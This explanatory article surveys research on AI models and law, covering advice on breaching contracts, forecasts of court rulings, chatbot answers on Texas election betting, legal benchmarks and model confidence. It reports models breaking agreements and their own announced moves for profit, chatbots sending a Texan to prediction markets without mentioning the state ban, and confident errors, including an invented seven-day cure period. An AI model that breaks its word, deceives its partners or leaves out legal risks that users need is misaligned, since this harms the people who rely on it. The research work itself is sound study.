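Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all replaced the models in the study, and nobody appears to have repeated it on their successors. Rizner says in *Why AI Will Create More Legal Work, Not Less* (2026), a Legal Tech Monitor podcast interview, that open-source models had not yet become prominent when he and Krzus ran the study. Two related experiments from 2026 concern what models do with their own agreements rather than what they advise.

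*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested how Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiate catering contracts and then carry them out. One model played the supplier and another the customer, over several weeks of payments and production in which prices changed, food spoiled and deliveries went missing. Models whose partner kept the contract broke it for extra profit in 16% to 90% of episodes. Making the contract easier to fulfil didn't stop this. Instructing the models not to break the contract, or adding institutional incentives to comply, cut the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%, though the models then earned much less.

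These weren't efficient breaches, because no court ensured that the other side was fully compensated. Yet even the lowest rate, 16%, is well above the 3.9% of cases in which Claude Opus 4.1 advised breach under far more forgiving conditions. Anthropic may have changed its models since, or a model may give stricter advice than it follows. The experiments differ too much to tell which, but it would be unwise to assume that Claude Opus 5 still gives the same advice as Claude Opus 4.1.

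In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), nine frontier models each announced a move in a simple game and could then make a different one. They did so in about 56.6% of scenarios. Some of these changes helped the model at the other players' expense, some helped the group at the model's own expense, and some benefited everyone. Models that broke their word at similar rates did so in quite different ways, which is another reason not to infer a model's moral outlook from its rate alone.

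### Disclosure and a model of record

Rizner and Krzus recommend that practitioners disclose which models and prompts they use and check important advice with several systems. They suggest naming a "model of record" in the contract if both parties expect to rely on AI.

They work at Filevine, which sells AI software to lawyers. Its chief executive said in the same interview that the company already uses several models to answer a single query and expects law firms to customise their own. A finding that the choice of model matters suits the company's business. A favourable choice of statistics could not by itself produce a 96-point gap, but a different wording of the question might have narrowed it, as the attorney instruction did.

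Disclosure is the most useful of these proposals, partly because a lawyer may not know which model produced the advice. OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) describes a version of GPT-6 Astra with settings and context for legal work. Harvey and Legora, which make legal software, can build their own products on it. A firm that buys such a product may take on one provider's leanings without comparing them with another's. Settings can also change the advice. The ordinary instruction to "act as the client's attorney" moved Gemini and Claude by more than 20 points in opposite directions.

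A model of record makes sense if the parties want a model to settle their disputes, an arrangement similar to the "choice of model" clause that Arbel and Hoffman propose. It makes less sense for private advice, because a supplier can't stop a customer from asking another model, and providers withdraw models while long contracts are still running. Parties who care whether either of them may pay instead of performing can address this in the contract, either with a liquidated-damages clause that describes payment as an acceptable alternative to performance or with a sentence stating that it isn't.

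## Predicting how a court will rule

A client deciding whether to break a contract, or settle a lawsuit over one, may care less about the best reading of the law than about what a court will probably do. Holmes considered these the same question. In the same 1897 essay in which he reduced the duty to keep a contract to a prediction about damages, he defined the law as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". H.L.A. Hart and others objected that people who accept a rule use it to guide their own conduct, and that a judge in particular gets no help from predicting her own vote.

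Forecasting also takes different knowledge. The US Supreme Court chooses its cases, and *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) explains that it mostly chooses ones the justices suspect a lower court got wrong. In the term that began in October 2024, it reversed the lower court 73% of the time, so someone who knew no law could have been right that often by predicting reversal in every case.

Legal expertise can help surprisingly little in predicting rulings. Stiglitz recounts a contest in the 2002 term between a statistical model and 83 law professors and appellate lawyers, who each forecast only cases in their own field. The model used six facts about each case, such as the circuit it came from and the type of party appealing, and predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly. The experts' individual predictions were right 59% of the time, and pooling them raised this to 66%.

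A model's own view of a case can also distort its forecast. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) asked 32 models how they would have voted in 1,749 Supreme Court cases. On a single left–right scale, the models clustered more tightly than the justices, and all of them were to the left of the moderate conservatives John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy. A model that reported its own vote as its forecast would therefore be a poor guide to a conservative court. Katz and Zamir found that asking models who will win, rather than who should win, made them somewhat less formalistic.

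### Whether the model has read the decision

A model's training data may include the decision it is asked to predict, a problem called contamination. The model can then score well by recalling the outcome instead of forecasting it, as models may have done on the famous Supreme Court cases described earlier.

Changing the parties' names, as Blair-Stanek and Van Durme did, does little to prevent a model from recalling cases it saw in training. Testing it on cases decided after its training ended works better. According to *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), comparing results from before and after that date is now a standard check. A sharp fall in accuracy suggests that the model had been remembering the earlier outcomes, although with courts it may also mean that the later cases were harder.

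The outcome can still reach a forecast in other ways. A model with web search can look up the ruling. In Stiglitz's study, the forecasting model learned from the 2010 to 2023 terms and forecast the 2024 term, so its training data did not include the rulings it forecast. But Stiglitz used frontier models to turn the briefs and hearing transcripts into structured summaries for it. If any of those frontier models had trained on news of the 2024 rulings, the summaries could have contained hints of the results.

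Publishing a forecast before the ruling avoids most of these problems. The Economist has done this with SCOTUSbot since summer 2025, and Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge* invited people to compete with it. The Washington Examiner's *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings* reports one such forecast, that President Trump would lose the case on birthright citizenship. But results accumulate slowly because the Court decides only 50 to 60 argued cases a term, and providers have usually replaced the models by the time the results are in.

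### Forecasts from several providers

In the broadest comparison of providers, *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 forecast every argued case of the term that began in October 2025. All four models came out before the term opened, so their original training can't have included its decisions.

The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but Stillwell and Harrington conclude that the usual measures overstated their ability. Much of the models' accuracy on individual justices came from the Court's ordinary ideological alignment. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically charged cases that the Court later decided on narrow, technical grounds.

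Suppose a model predicts that the six conservative justices will vote to reverse and the three liberals to affirm, but the Court reverses unanimously. The model predicted the outcome and six of the nine votes correctly, but it wrongly treated the case as one that would divide the justices politically, when they found a point they could all accept.

The study's abstract doesn't give each model's accuracy or how often the four disagreed. No published test appears to report both for undecided cases, whether at the Supreme Court or the European Court of Human Rights. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found strongly correlated errors across three providers' models in forecasts outside the law, which suggests that the models would often be wrong about the same cases.

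In a much smaller test, National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (June 2026) compared three legal products' forecasts of *Chatrie v. United States*, published before the Court had ruled. Police investigating a bank robbery had obtained a warrant for Google's data on phones near the bank, and Chatrie wanted the resulting evidence excluded. CoCounsel, Harvey and Lexis Protégé all received the same briefs, part of the record and the hearing transcript.

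All three products forecast that Chatrie would win. A forecaster who knew nothing about the case should also have guessed reversal, although 14 of the 15 judges in the court below had voted against him. Two of the products predicted a 5–4 vote, and the third predicted 7–2, with Justices Kavanaugh and Barrett moving to Chatrie's side. Each product ran only once, so this difference may come from variation between runs. The products may also share underlying models, which would make their agreement less informative. The prompt also mixed two tasks by telling each product to act as the justices deciding the case and to predict how each justice would vote.

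### One model against the crowd

Stiglitz gives more detailed results, though for a single model. He further trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on how each justice had voted. The table compares its forecasts for the 2024 term with those of other methods. Stiglitz rebuilt the two older statistical models for that term.

| Forecaster | Votes predicted correctly | Cases predicted correctly |
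|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, further trained | 74% | 82% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 81% | 76% |
| Statistical model from 2017 | 68% | 75% |
| Six-fact model from 2002 | 68% | 72% |
| Always predicting reversal | 65% | 73% |

*Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions* (2017) analyses more than 600,000 predictions from FantasySCOTUS, an online tournament, covering nearly 450 cases. It finds that the crowd's accuracy peaked at over 80%. The crowd had an advantage over Stiglitz's model because people could read commentary and change their forecasts until shortly before the ruling, while the model's forecast was final as soon as the hearing ended.

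The model's lead on cases is less impressive than it looks. The published figures imply that, of 56 cases, the model got 46 right, the crowd got about 43, and a forecaster who always predicted reversal would have gotten 41. They also imply that the model predicted affirmance in only nine cases and was right in seven. The forecaster would have been right in the other two, so those nine cases account for the model's whole five-case lead over that forecaster. Flipping a coin for each of the nine would do at least as well as the model about 9% of the time. Stiglitz acknowledges that the sample is small.

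Stiglitz mentions in a footnote that Amit Haim and colleagues tested several general-purpose models by prompting them, without further training. The models correctly predicted 76% to 82% of cases from the 2023 term, slightly below the human crowd. The term had fewer than 60 cases, so the best and worst models differed by only three or four cases, too few to rank the models.

Newer models may well do better. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and even the four models that Stillwell and Harrington tested are more than a year old. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that, on a benchmark of general questions, several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

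Stiglitz's model was most accurate on cases decided in June, when the Court releases many of its most controversial rulings. It correctly predicted 90% of those cases, which Stiglitz attributes partly to how closely the rulings follow ideological lines. A year later, Stillwell and Harrington found that models relied too heavily on ideology. Both findings may be true, because a model can predict the right winner and still expect too many dissents. Ideology may also be a less reliable predictor in some terms than in others.

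### Scoring a probability

Accuracy treats a forecast of 51% and one of 99% alike, since both are correct if the Court reverses. The Brier score also takes account of how sure the forecaster was. It is the squared gap between the stated probability of reversal, *f*, and the outcome, *o*, which is 1 if the Court reverses and 0 if it affirms:

Brier score = (*f* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. If the Court reverses, a 90% forecast of reversal scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and a 60% forecast scores 0.16. If the Court affirms, they score 0.81 and 0.36. The 90% forecast therefore scores 0.15 better if the Court reverses and 0.45 worse if it affirms, so it does better on average only if the real chance of reversal is above 75%.

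| Forecast of reversal | Score if reversed | Score if affirmed | Average when the real chance is 60% | Average when the real chance is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In general, if the real chance of reversal is *q*,

average score = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*f* − *q*)²

A forecast's expected Brier score, where lower is better, is the sum of two terms. The first is the uncertainty of the case, which no forecaster can remove, and the second is the penalty for stating the wrong probability. When the real chance is 60%, the first term is 0.24, and a forecast of 90% adds 0.09, for a total of 0.33. A forecaster who always answers 50% would do better, with 0.25, even though the 90% forecast picked the likelier winner.

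On individual votes, Stiglitz's model had an average Brier score of 0.17, compared with 0.35 for a forecaster who is always certain of reversal. That baseline is easy to beat, because no sensible forecaster would be certain every time. A forecaster who knew only that 65% of votes were to reverse, and gave that probability for every vote, would score 0.65 × 0.35, or 0.23, which the model still beats, but by 0.06 instead of 0.18.

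Stiglitz also finds the model well calibrated, meaning that votes it rates 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Its stated probabilities were off by about six percentage points on average. Calibration alone isn't enough, though, because the forecaster who gives 65% for every vote is perfectly calibrated but no help to anyone with a particular case. The *Chatrie* prompt specified "high", "medium" or "low" confidence, which can be scored this way only after someone decides what probabilities those words represent.

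### Which judge decides

The same nine justices hear nearly every Supreme Court case, so a model can learn their individual habits. Stiglitz trained versions of his model with and without transcripts of the hearings. The transcripts greatly improved its predictions for Justices Jackson and Sotomayor but made almost no difference for Justices Alito, Thomas and Barrett. Lower-court judges are harder to study individually because the public record on each is usually smaller.

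In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) tested how much the judge's identity matters in French appeals over where children should live after their parents separate. The Civil Code lists factors to consider but doesn't weight them, so judges have a great deal of discretion. The data covered 18,937 rulings from 2007 to 2017, each awarding a child's residence to the mother, the father or both.

Zambrano trained some models on the rulings of a single judge and another on rulings pooled from many judges. The best single-judge models reached an F1 of 92.85, compared with 82.63 for the pooled model, which had 20 to 100 times as many examples. What a model learned about one judge didn't carry over to others, as one would expect if judges weigh the same facts differently.

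These results probably overstate the effect of the judge. The 92.85 is the best score among many single-judge models, and a judge who almost always rules the same way is easy to predict. Local differences between families may also contribute, because a model trained on one judge also learns about the area that judge serves. Fathers won 16% of the rulings in Paris and 30% in Agen. The models also took their facts from the judgments, where judges describe a family after deciding what should happen to it, so a model could learn how a judge writes up a win for the mother without being able to predict one.

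Giving several judges the same file is a cleaner test. Zambrano considers this impractical, but Spamann and Klöhn did it with a war-crimes appeal, and the ten judges who read one version split six to four.

For someone with a pending appeal, a single probability can hide this kind of disagreement. US appeals courts usually assign three judges to a case. Suppose a client has a 90% chance of winning before half of the possible panels and a 30% chance before the other half. Until the court names the panel, the best forecast is 60%, with an average Brier score of 0.24. Once the client knows the panel, the best forecast is either 90% or 30%, and the average score improves to 0.15. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., began announcing its panels earlier to make cases easier to predict, and Stiglitz points out that courts could also announce them later if they thought prediction had gone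 too far. If a user knows the panel but doesn't name the judges when asking a model, the best forecast the model can give is still 60%.

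## Advice to the public on betting on elections in Texas

Whether someone in Austin commits a crime by betting $100 on a Senate race depends partly on a question that has divided federal appeals courts. *Do chatbots help Texans bet on elections?* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026), a paper by two Princeton researchers, tests what five consumer chatbots tell someone who wants to place such a bet.

### A state ban and a federal market

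The Texas Penal Code makes it a misdemeanour to bet "on the result of any political nomination, appointment, or election." It defines a bet as an agreement to win or lose something of value "solely or partially by chance", so a bettor can't escape the ban just by showing that picking winners takes some skill. According to Prem and Kshirsagar, betting on elections is illegal in 32 states, including Texas.

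Prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket sell contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. A buyer who pays 60 cents for a $1 contract on a candidate gains 40 cents if the candidate wins and loses 60 cents otherwise. Kalshi argues that its contracts are financial products under federal law. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of derivatives, has licensed Kalshi's exchange. The Commodity Exchange Act gives the CFTC "exclusive jurisdiction" over swaps traded on such exchanges. The Act defines swaps to include contracts whose payment depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence".

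Kalshi's argument relies on preemption. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a valid federal law displaces a state law that conflicts with it. Courts recognise three overlapping forms:

- Express preemption applies when the federal statute itself displaces state law.
- Field preemption applies when Congress has regulated a subject so fully that it leaves the states no room.
- Conflict preemption applies when nobody could obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do.

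If any of these applied to election contracts on a licensed exchange, Texas could not enforce its ban against people trading there. It could still enforce the ban against two friends who bet on the same race in a bar.

### Three rulings on sports

Three federal appeals courts ruled on Kalshi's argument in 2026. All three cases concerned sports contracts, and the courts decided only whether to block state regulators while the lawsuits continue.

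| Court | Are sports contracts swaps? | If they are swaps, does federal law displace state gambling law? |
|---|---|---|
| Third Circuit (April) | Yes | Yes |
| Ninth Circuit (August) | Probably not | Yes |
| Sixth Circuit (September) | Kalshi has not shown that they are | No |

Kalshi lost two of the three cases, but two of the courts agreed with Kalshi that states can't regulate swaps on a licensed exchange. Its main obstacle is therefore the definition of a swap.

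In *KalshiEX, LLC v. Flaherty* (Porter, 2026), the Third Circuit reasoned that the result of a game meets the definition because it has financial consequences for sponsors, advertisers and television networks. Kalshi needed to show only a "reasonable chance" of winning, which in that court can be less than an even chance. One of the three judges dissented.

The Ninth Circuit read the same words more narrowly in *KalshiEX, LLC v. Assad* (Nelson and Lee, 2026). It held that an event must be inherently associated with a financial consequence, because almost anything affects somebody's income. Nelson and Lee also argue that ordinary speakers would not call the result of a game an "event". This is a dispute about ordinary meaning, like the one over whether "landscaping" covers a trampoline. Judges who all start from the text disagree about it, and Lee's separate opinion calls the Third Circuit's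 approach "more literalist".

In *KalshiEX LLC v. Schuler* (2026), the Sixth Circuit ruled against Kalshi on whether its contracts are swaps. The court also held that federal law would not displace the gambling laws of Ohio and Tennessee even if the contracts were swaps.

### Why elections could come out differently

None of these rulings decides whether Texas can ban trading on elections. The Ninth Circuit sent Kalshi's election contracts back to the trial court, which had not considered whether they are swaps.

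The reasoning about sports only partly applies to elections. It is easier to argue that a Senate race has economic consequences than that one baseball game does, since senators vote on taxes and spending. But if a game counts as an event and its result does not, a court could say the same of an election and its result.

The Ninth Circuit also relied on a CFTC regulation that bars exchanges from listing contracts involving "gaming". That word fits sports much better than elections. In 2024, while defending its election contracts in another court, Kalshi argued that "gaming" referred to things like the Super Bowl. The regulation also bars contracts that involve an activity unlawful under state law. Texas could argue that this covers election contracts because betting on elections is a crime there. Kalshi could reply that the activity in question is the election, which is legal.

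The Supreme Court may settle some of this. On 9 November it had three petitions before it, from two of the three cases (Vladeck, *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*, 2026). Ohio and 38 other states have urged the Court to hear New Jersey's case (Tupikova, *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*, 2026). Kalshi accepts that the appeals courts disagree but wants the justices to wait for a new CFTC rule (ReadWrite, *Kalshi concedes circuit split but asks Supreme Court to wait*, 8 December 2026).

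Texas is in the Fifth Circuit, which was not among the three courts. Louisiana is in the same circuit, so a dispute there could lead to a ruling that binds federal courts in Texas. Law360's *Missouri, Louisiana Sued By Prediction Market Giants* reports that Polymarket has sued Louisiana to prevent enforcement there. ReadWrite's *CFTC and Justice Department sue Arkansas and Louisiana over event-contract crackdowns* (2026) reports that the federal government followed with its own suit in November.

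Some states are enforcing their laws in the meantime. In October, Utah charged Kalshi and its two founders with felonies, one day after the CFTC sued to stop the state from applying its gambling laws to the company. Texas's ban applies to the person placing the bet, so users there have a personal stake in the outcome of the dispute.

### Three questions from one user

Prem and Kshirsagar tested the free versions of five chatbots: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Perplexity's default model. They turned off memory, cleared stored data before each conversation and spread the questions over several days. They did ten runs with each chatbot and coded the answers by hand.

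Each run had two separate conversations. In one, the user asked only whether betting on elections is legal in Texas. In the other, the user said they lived in Austin and wanted to bet $100 on the Senate race between Paxton and Talarico, then asked what the odds were and where to place the bet. The user did not name a platform. After the chatbot replied, the user asked about any restrictions.

| What the user asked | What the chatbots answered |
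|---|---|
| Whether betting on elections is legal in Texas | All 50 answers mentioned the ban, and most added that federal law might override it |
| The odds and where to bet | 48 of 50 directed the user to a prediction market, and 37 presented it as lawful, sometimes with a caveat; fewer than half mentioned the ban |
| Whether any restrictions apply | Answers raised the federal argument again but generally endorsed the markets |

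If fewer than half of the 50 answers to the betting request mentioned the ban, at least 24 directed the user to a market without mentioning the ban. At least 11 others directed the user to a market without presenting it as lawful, though some of these may also have left out the ban.

The post's text gives only combined totals for the five chatbots, but these limit how much the chatbots could have differed. All but two of the 50 runs directed the user to a market, so at least three chatbots did so every time, and each did so at least eight times out of ten. Switching providers would have made little difference on that point. The chatbots could have differed much more on whether the bet was lawful. A total of 37 could mean seven or eight such answers from each chatbot, or almost all of the answers from four chatbots and none from the fifth.

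Commercial ties don't fully explain the referrals. Kalshi and Polymarket have announced partnerships to put their data into results from Google, Perplexity and Grok. The post lists no such partnership for OpenAI or Anthropic, yet their chatbots also sent the user to a market in at least eight runs out of ten. Prediction markets provide what someone asking for odds and a place to bet is looking for, and an ordinary web search might well return the same links.

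### How the question changed the answer

When users asked directly about the law, the chatbots usually described both the state ban and the federal argument against it. They mostly gave the markets' side when users asked for a place to bet, and often left out the ban even though they evidently had that information or could find it.

This differs from the prompt sensitivity in the insurance experiments because here the users asked for different things. A chatbot could give both answers without contradicting itself, since the ban exists and Kalshi offers the contract. But both users face the same legal risk, and the one who doesn't know to ask about it probably most needs to hear about it.

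The follow-up about restrictions came after the chatbot had recommended a market. A model may then justify its earlier answer, or assume the user will bet and list only practical limits. Asking about restrictions in a fresh conversation would show how the chatbot answers the legal question without these effects. Asking directly whether a Texan may bet on the race through Kalshi would also help, because the knowledge check mentioned neither prediction markets nor the user's plan.

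Sending the same request from a state without a ban would also be a useful comparison. If the answers were the same, the user's location probably had little effect on them. All 50 betting requests had the same wording and came from the same city, so the results may not apply to other requests.

### What the test leaves open about the law

The figure of 37 is not a count of errors, because an answer that presents the market as lawful might turn out to be right, and some of the 37 answers warned that the law was unsettled. Prem and Kshirsagar don't try to decide whether the market is lawful.

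The researchers argue that the Texas ban should be treated as in force until a court holds otherwise, because gambling and elections are traditionally state matters and federal law displaces state law only when Congress clearly meant it to. This is sensible advice for a bettor, who risks a criminal charge if the markets are wrong about the law. But the presumption behind it is disputed. The Third Circuit held that the federal statute's text overcame any such presumption, while the Ninth Circuit declined to apply it when deciding whether the statute expressly displaces state law.

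The chatbots' providers may also face legal risk under a recent Texas law that forbids deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" crime. Prem and Kshirsagar leave open whether a link to a prediction market could violate the law. Intent would probably be hard to prove from an answer that only lists places to bet.

### What counts as a good answer for the public

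Benchmarks of legal help differ on whether an answer like the one given to the Austin user would be good. *Pub-LawBench* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing tests reward answers that suit lawyers but don't help the public. Its example is a tenant whose heater has been broken for weeks and who asks about withholding rent. A lawyer might want the relevant doctrine and precedents, but the tenant needs to know to send the landlord written notice and put the rent in escrow instead of simply not paying.

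Their benchmark, presented at the ACL conference on computational linguistics, has nine question-answering tasks and four drafting tasks. It adds three measures meant for the public: whether an answer covers the essential points, whether it is legally sound, and whether its format is usable. Coverage is the simplest:

coverage = essential points in the answer / essential points in the reference answer

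The measure of legal soundness fits the benchmark's purpose less well. One fifth of it depends on how many professional legal terms the answer uses, and the prompts tell models to write in professional legal language. Both could favour answers that the tenant would struggle to follow.

The benchmark tested 17 models. The published averages below use conventional measures, such as accuracy and similarity to a reference answer, not the three public-oriented ones. The last column leaves out the two tasks on giving concise legal advice.

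| Model | Provider | Published average | Average without the two advice tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 71.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 3 | Google | 70.0 | 75.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 69.0 | 66.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 65.2 | 69.2 |

Those two tasks change the ranking. Six of the nine commercial models scored between 82 and 85 on both, while Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 all scored about 29 on one and 56 on the other. The scores cluster so tightly that the gap looks more like a difference in answer format than in legal skill. This makes the ranking weak evidence about which provider gives the public better advice. It is weaker still because nine of the 13 datasets are in Chinese and providers have since released newer models.

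Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* sets a standard closer to what a law firm would want. Models answer questions of US law using case-law and web search, with up to three hours for each question. Practising lawyers wrote the questions and listed the points that an answer must contain to pass, about nine per question on average. Another language model judges whether each answer contains all of them.

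Claude Opus 5 led on 17 August with 55.29%, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 49.52% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 48.08%. With partial credit, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.58%. Small omissions can produce a gap this large between the two scores. If an answer had a 91% chance of including each of nine points, independently, it would include all nine only about 43% of the time.

Vals AI describes Claude Opus 5 as the best model for legal research, but the evidence is weak. Claude Opus 5 answered 115 of 208 questions correctly, and Claude Fable 5 answered 103. That 12-question lead would be statistically significant only if the two models' results differed on fewer than about 38 questions.

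The next table shows the share of questions each model passed in three areas relevant to the Texas dispute. It includes the top model on the list from each of four providers and two models from the Princeton test.

| Model | Provider | Administrative and regulatory | Constitutional and civil rights | Criminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 65% | 45% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 61% | 34% | 44% |
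| Grok 4.6 | xAI | 62% | 37% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | 42% | 32% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna* | OpenAI | 48% | 34% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Flash* | Google | 27% | 8% | 12% |

*Also in the Princeton test.

The list doesn't include Gemini 4 Argon or Claude Fable 5.1, which came out later. The free models that many people use can be much weaker than a provider's best model. They also usually answer within seconds, while Claude Opus 5 took about 31 minutes and cost $6.76 per question on this benchmark.

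Every model did worse on questions that required reconciling conflicting authorities, such as courts that disagree. Across all the models, 20.7% of answers to these questions passed, compared with 28.4% overall. Whether an election bet is legal in Texas is a question of this kind.

Suppose a lawyer listed five essential points for the Austin user: the odds, a place to bet, the Texas ban, the federal argument against it, and the lack of a ruling that settles the matter in Texas. An answer that gave only the odds and a place to bet would get 40% for coverage in Pub-LawBench and fail under Vals AI's rule. An answer that omitted only the ban would get 80% for coverage but still fail under Vals AI's rule. Neither method requires the lawyer to decide which side is right, because the list can require only that an answer report the dispute.

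## How sure the models say they are

A model can be too sure of a wrong answer, or too sure of one answer when several are defensible. Researchers have mostly studied the first problem, because they need only an answer key to detect it. An example of the second is a model that gives a Texan links to prediction markets when he asks where to bet on a Senate race. He has little reason to suspect that federal courts disagree about those markets.

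### Confident errors on Indian contract law

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three products in early 2026 on the same 60 short disputes: ChatGPT running GPT-5.2, Meta AI through WhatsApp, and the free version of Perplexity. Fifty disputes concerned established contract doctrine. The other ten concerned specific performance and related remedies, mostly under a 2018 amendment that gave Indian courts much less discretion to refuse to order a party to perform a contract. The prompt told each product to act as the equivalent of a Supreme Court justice and give a definitive verdict, the supporting statute and a confidence score from 1 to 10.

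John and colleagues then calculated a high-confidence error rate:

high-confidence error rate = wrong answers with a confidence of at least 9 / all answers

Suppose a product answers 20 cases, gets 5 wrong, and gives a confidence of at least 9 for 3 of those 5. Its high-confidence error rate is 3/20, or 15%. Because the formula divides by all the answers, this rate can't exceed the overall error rate, which is 25% here. A product can lower it by making fewer mistakes or by reporting lower confidence in its wrong answers. Dividing by only the wrong answers gives 3/5, or 60%, which is the share of wrong answers given with high confidence. The last column of the table shows this second rate, calculated from the published counts.

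| Product | Correct | Mean confidence (out of 10) | High-confidence error rate | Errors with confidence of at least 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 88.3% | 9.4 | 6.7% | 4 of 7 |
| Perplexity | 76.7% | 8.8 | 15.0% | 9 of 14 |
| Meta AI | 68.3% | 9.1 | 31.7% | 19 of 19 |

ChatGPT was the most confident on average but had the lowest high-confidence error rate, because it made the fewest mistakes. ChatGPT and Perplexity made too few errors to show which was more cautious when wrong. Meta AI still stands out for giving every one of its mistakes a confidence score of 9 or 10.

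In one dispute, a seller broke a contract and the buyer immediately hired someone else, then sued the seller for the cost. Indian law requires the buyer to give at least 30 days' written notice before hiring a replacement. Perplexity relied on a seven-day "cure period" that doesn't exist.

John and colleagues suspect that older judgments, which greatly outnumber recent ones in the training text, bias models towards the law as it stood before 2018. The scores support this only weakly, since each product got one fewer case right in the group containing the amendment than in the group on damages and contract terms.

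Only one of the 60 disputes tested unsettled law. The question was whether the amendment applies to contracts made before it took effect. India's Supreme Court held in 2022 that it does not, then recalled that judgment in 2024. To pass, an answer had to recognise that the earlier ruling no longer settled the matter. Meta AI treated the question as settled, with a confidence of 10. Picking a side is understandable because the prompt demanded a definitive verdict, but the prompt did not require a confidence of 10.

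For the other 59 disputes, high confidence is a fault only when the answer is wrong. Researchers can't check this for open questions, which have no answer key, but they can check whether models are less confident when competent people disagree more.

John and colleagues also surveyed 380 Indian law students, who did not see the products' answers. About 79% had come across a fake case citation from an AI tool, and 42% had done so several times. Those who had seen fakes several times rated how often they checked AI answers at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for students who had never seen one. Bad experiences may teach students to check, as the researchers suggest, but students who check more will also find more fakes. A student can find a fake case by searching a law report, but an overconfident reading of a real statute is harder to notice, and the survey didn't ask about it.

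### Hesitation where people disagree

In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, models answered 14 questions about each Supreme Court opinion, such as whether it follows the text of a law or its purpose. Each question offered two opposing answers and "Unknown/Hard to Say". The models chose "Unknown/Hard to Say" more often as the three annotators agreed less, and most often when all three gave different answers.

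The models could not see the annotators' answers. The instructions also discouraged them from choosing "Unknown/Hard to Say", allowing it only if the opinion offered no real evidence or the evidence was balanced, and not merely because the opinion discussed a point briefly. This is good evidence that models sometimes recognise a contested question.

It is less clear what the models were detecting. There were only three options, so when the annotators all differed, one of them must have chosen "Unknown/Hard to Say". An opinion that barely touches on a topic could make both people and models unsure, without the models detecting that informed readers would disagree. Classifying a judge's philosophy is also different from deciding a case. The researchers did ask the same models how a justice would answer the legal question itself, but allowed only yes or no answers.

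For most of the models, hesitation was also the most common kind of mismatch with an annotator. The exceptions were GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, whose most common mismatch was taking the opposite side. These three may commit to a side more readily, but the breakdown of mismatches doesn't show how often each model hesitated overall.

### Declining to answer

Models can also abstain when they shouldn't. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, collected 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later decision expressly overruled the earlier one. They gave five models the full text of the later decision and asked whether it had overruled the earlier case. The models could answer "true", "false" or "unknown", and the correct answer was always "true".

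| Model | True | False | Unknown | Correct when it took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 178 | 55 | 3 | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 5 | 131 | 95% |

GPT-5 was wrong in 55 cases, nearly a quarter of the total, and abstained in only 3. Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong in 5 but declined to answer in 131, more than half. If a wrong answer does *k* times as much harm as an abstention, the total harm is 55*k* + 3 for GPT-5 and 5*k* + 131 for Gemini, so Gemini is preferable only when *k* is above about 2.6.

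Much of that caution had little to do with the law. In another task, Zhang and colleagues asked the models to name the case or cases that each decision had overruled. Gemini named them all correctly for 173 decisions, yet it confirmed the overruling for only 100 when asked directly. So for at least 73 decisions, it named the overruled case but did not confirm that the court had overruled it. An "unknown" from a model may therefore reflect the form of the question more than doubt about the law.

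*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested newer models on questions where abstaining is sometimes correct. The test used 5,314 passages from US court opinions. Each passage cites an earlier case, but the description of that case's holding (the legal point it decided) was removed. The model had to pick the missing holding from five candidates or answer that none fits. For 1,670 passages, Demir had replaced the right candidate with a similar holding from another case, so "none" was the correct answer.

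| Model | Provider | Picked a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when the right one was there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Z.ai | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small | Mistral AI | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI | 85.6% | 2.1% |
| Jev* | TypeSafe | 30.1% | 26.2% |

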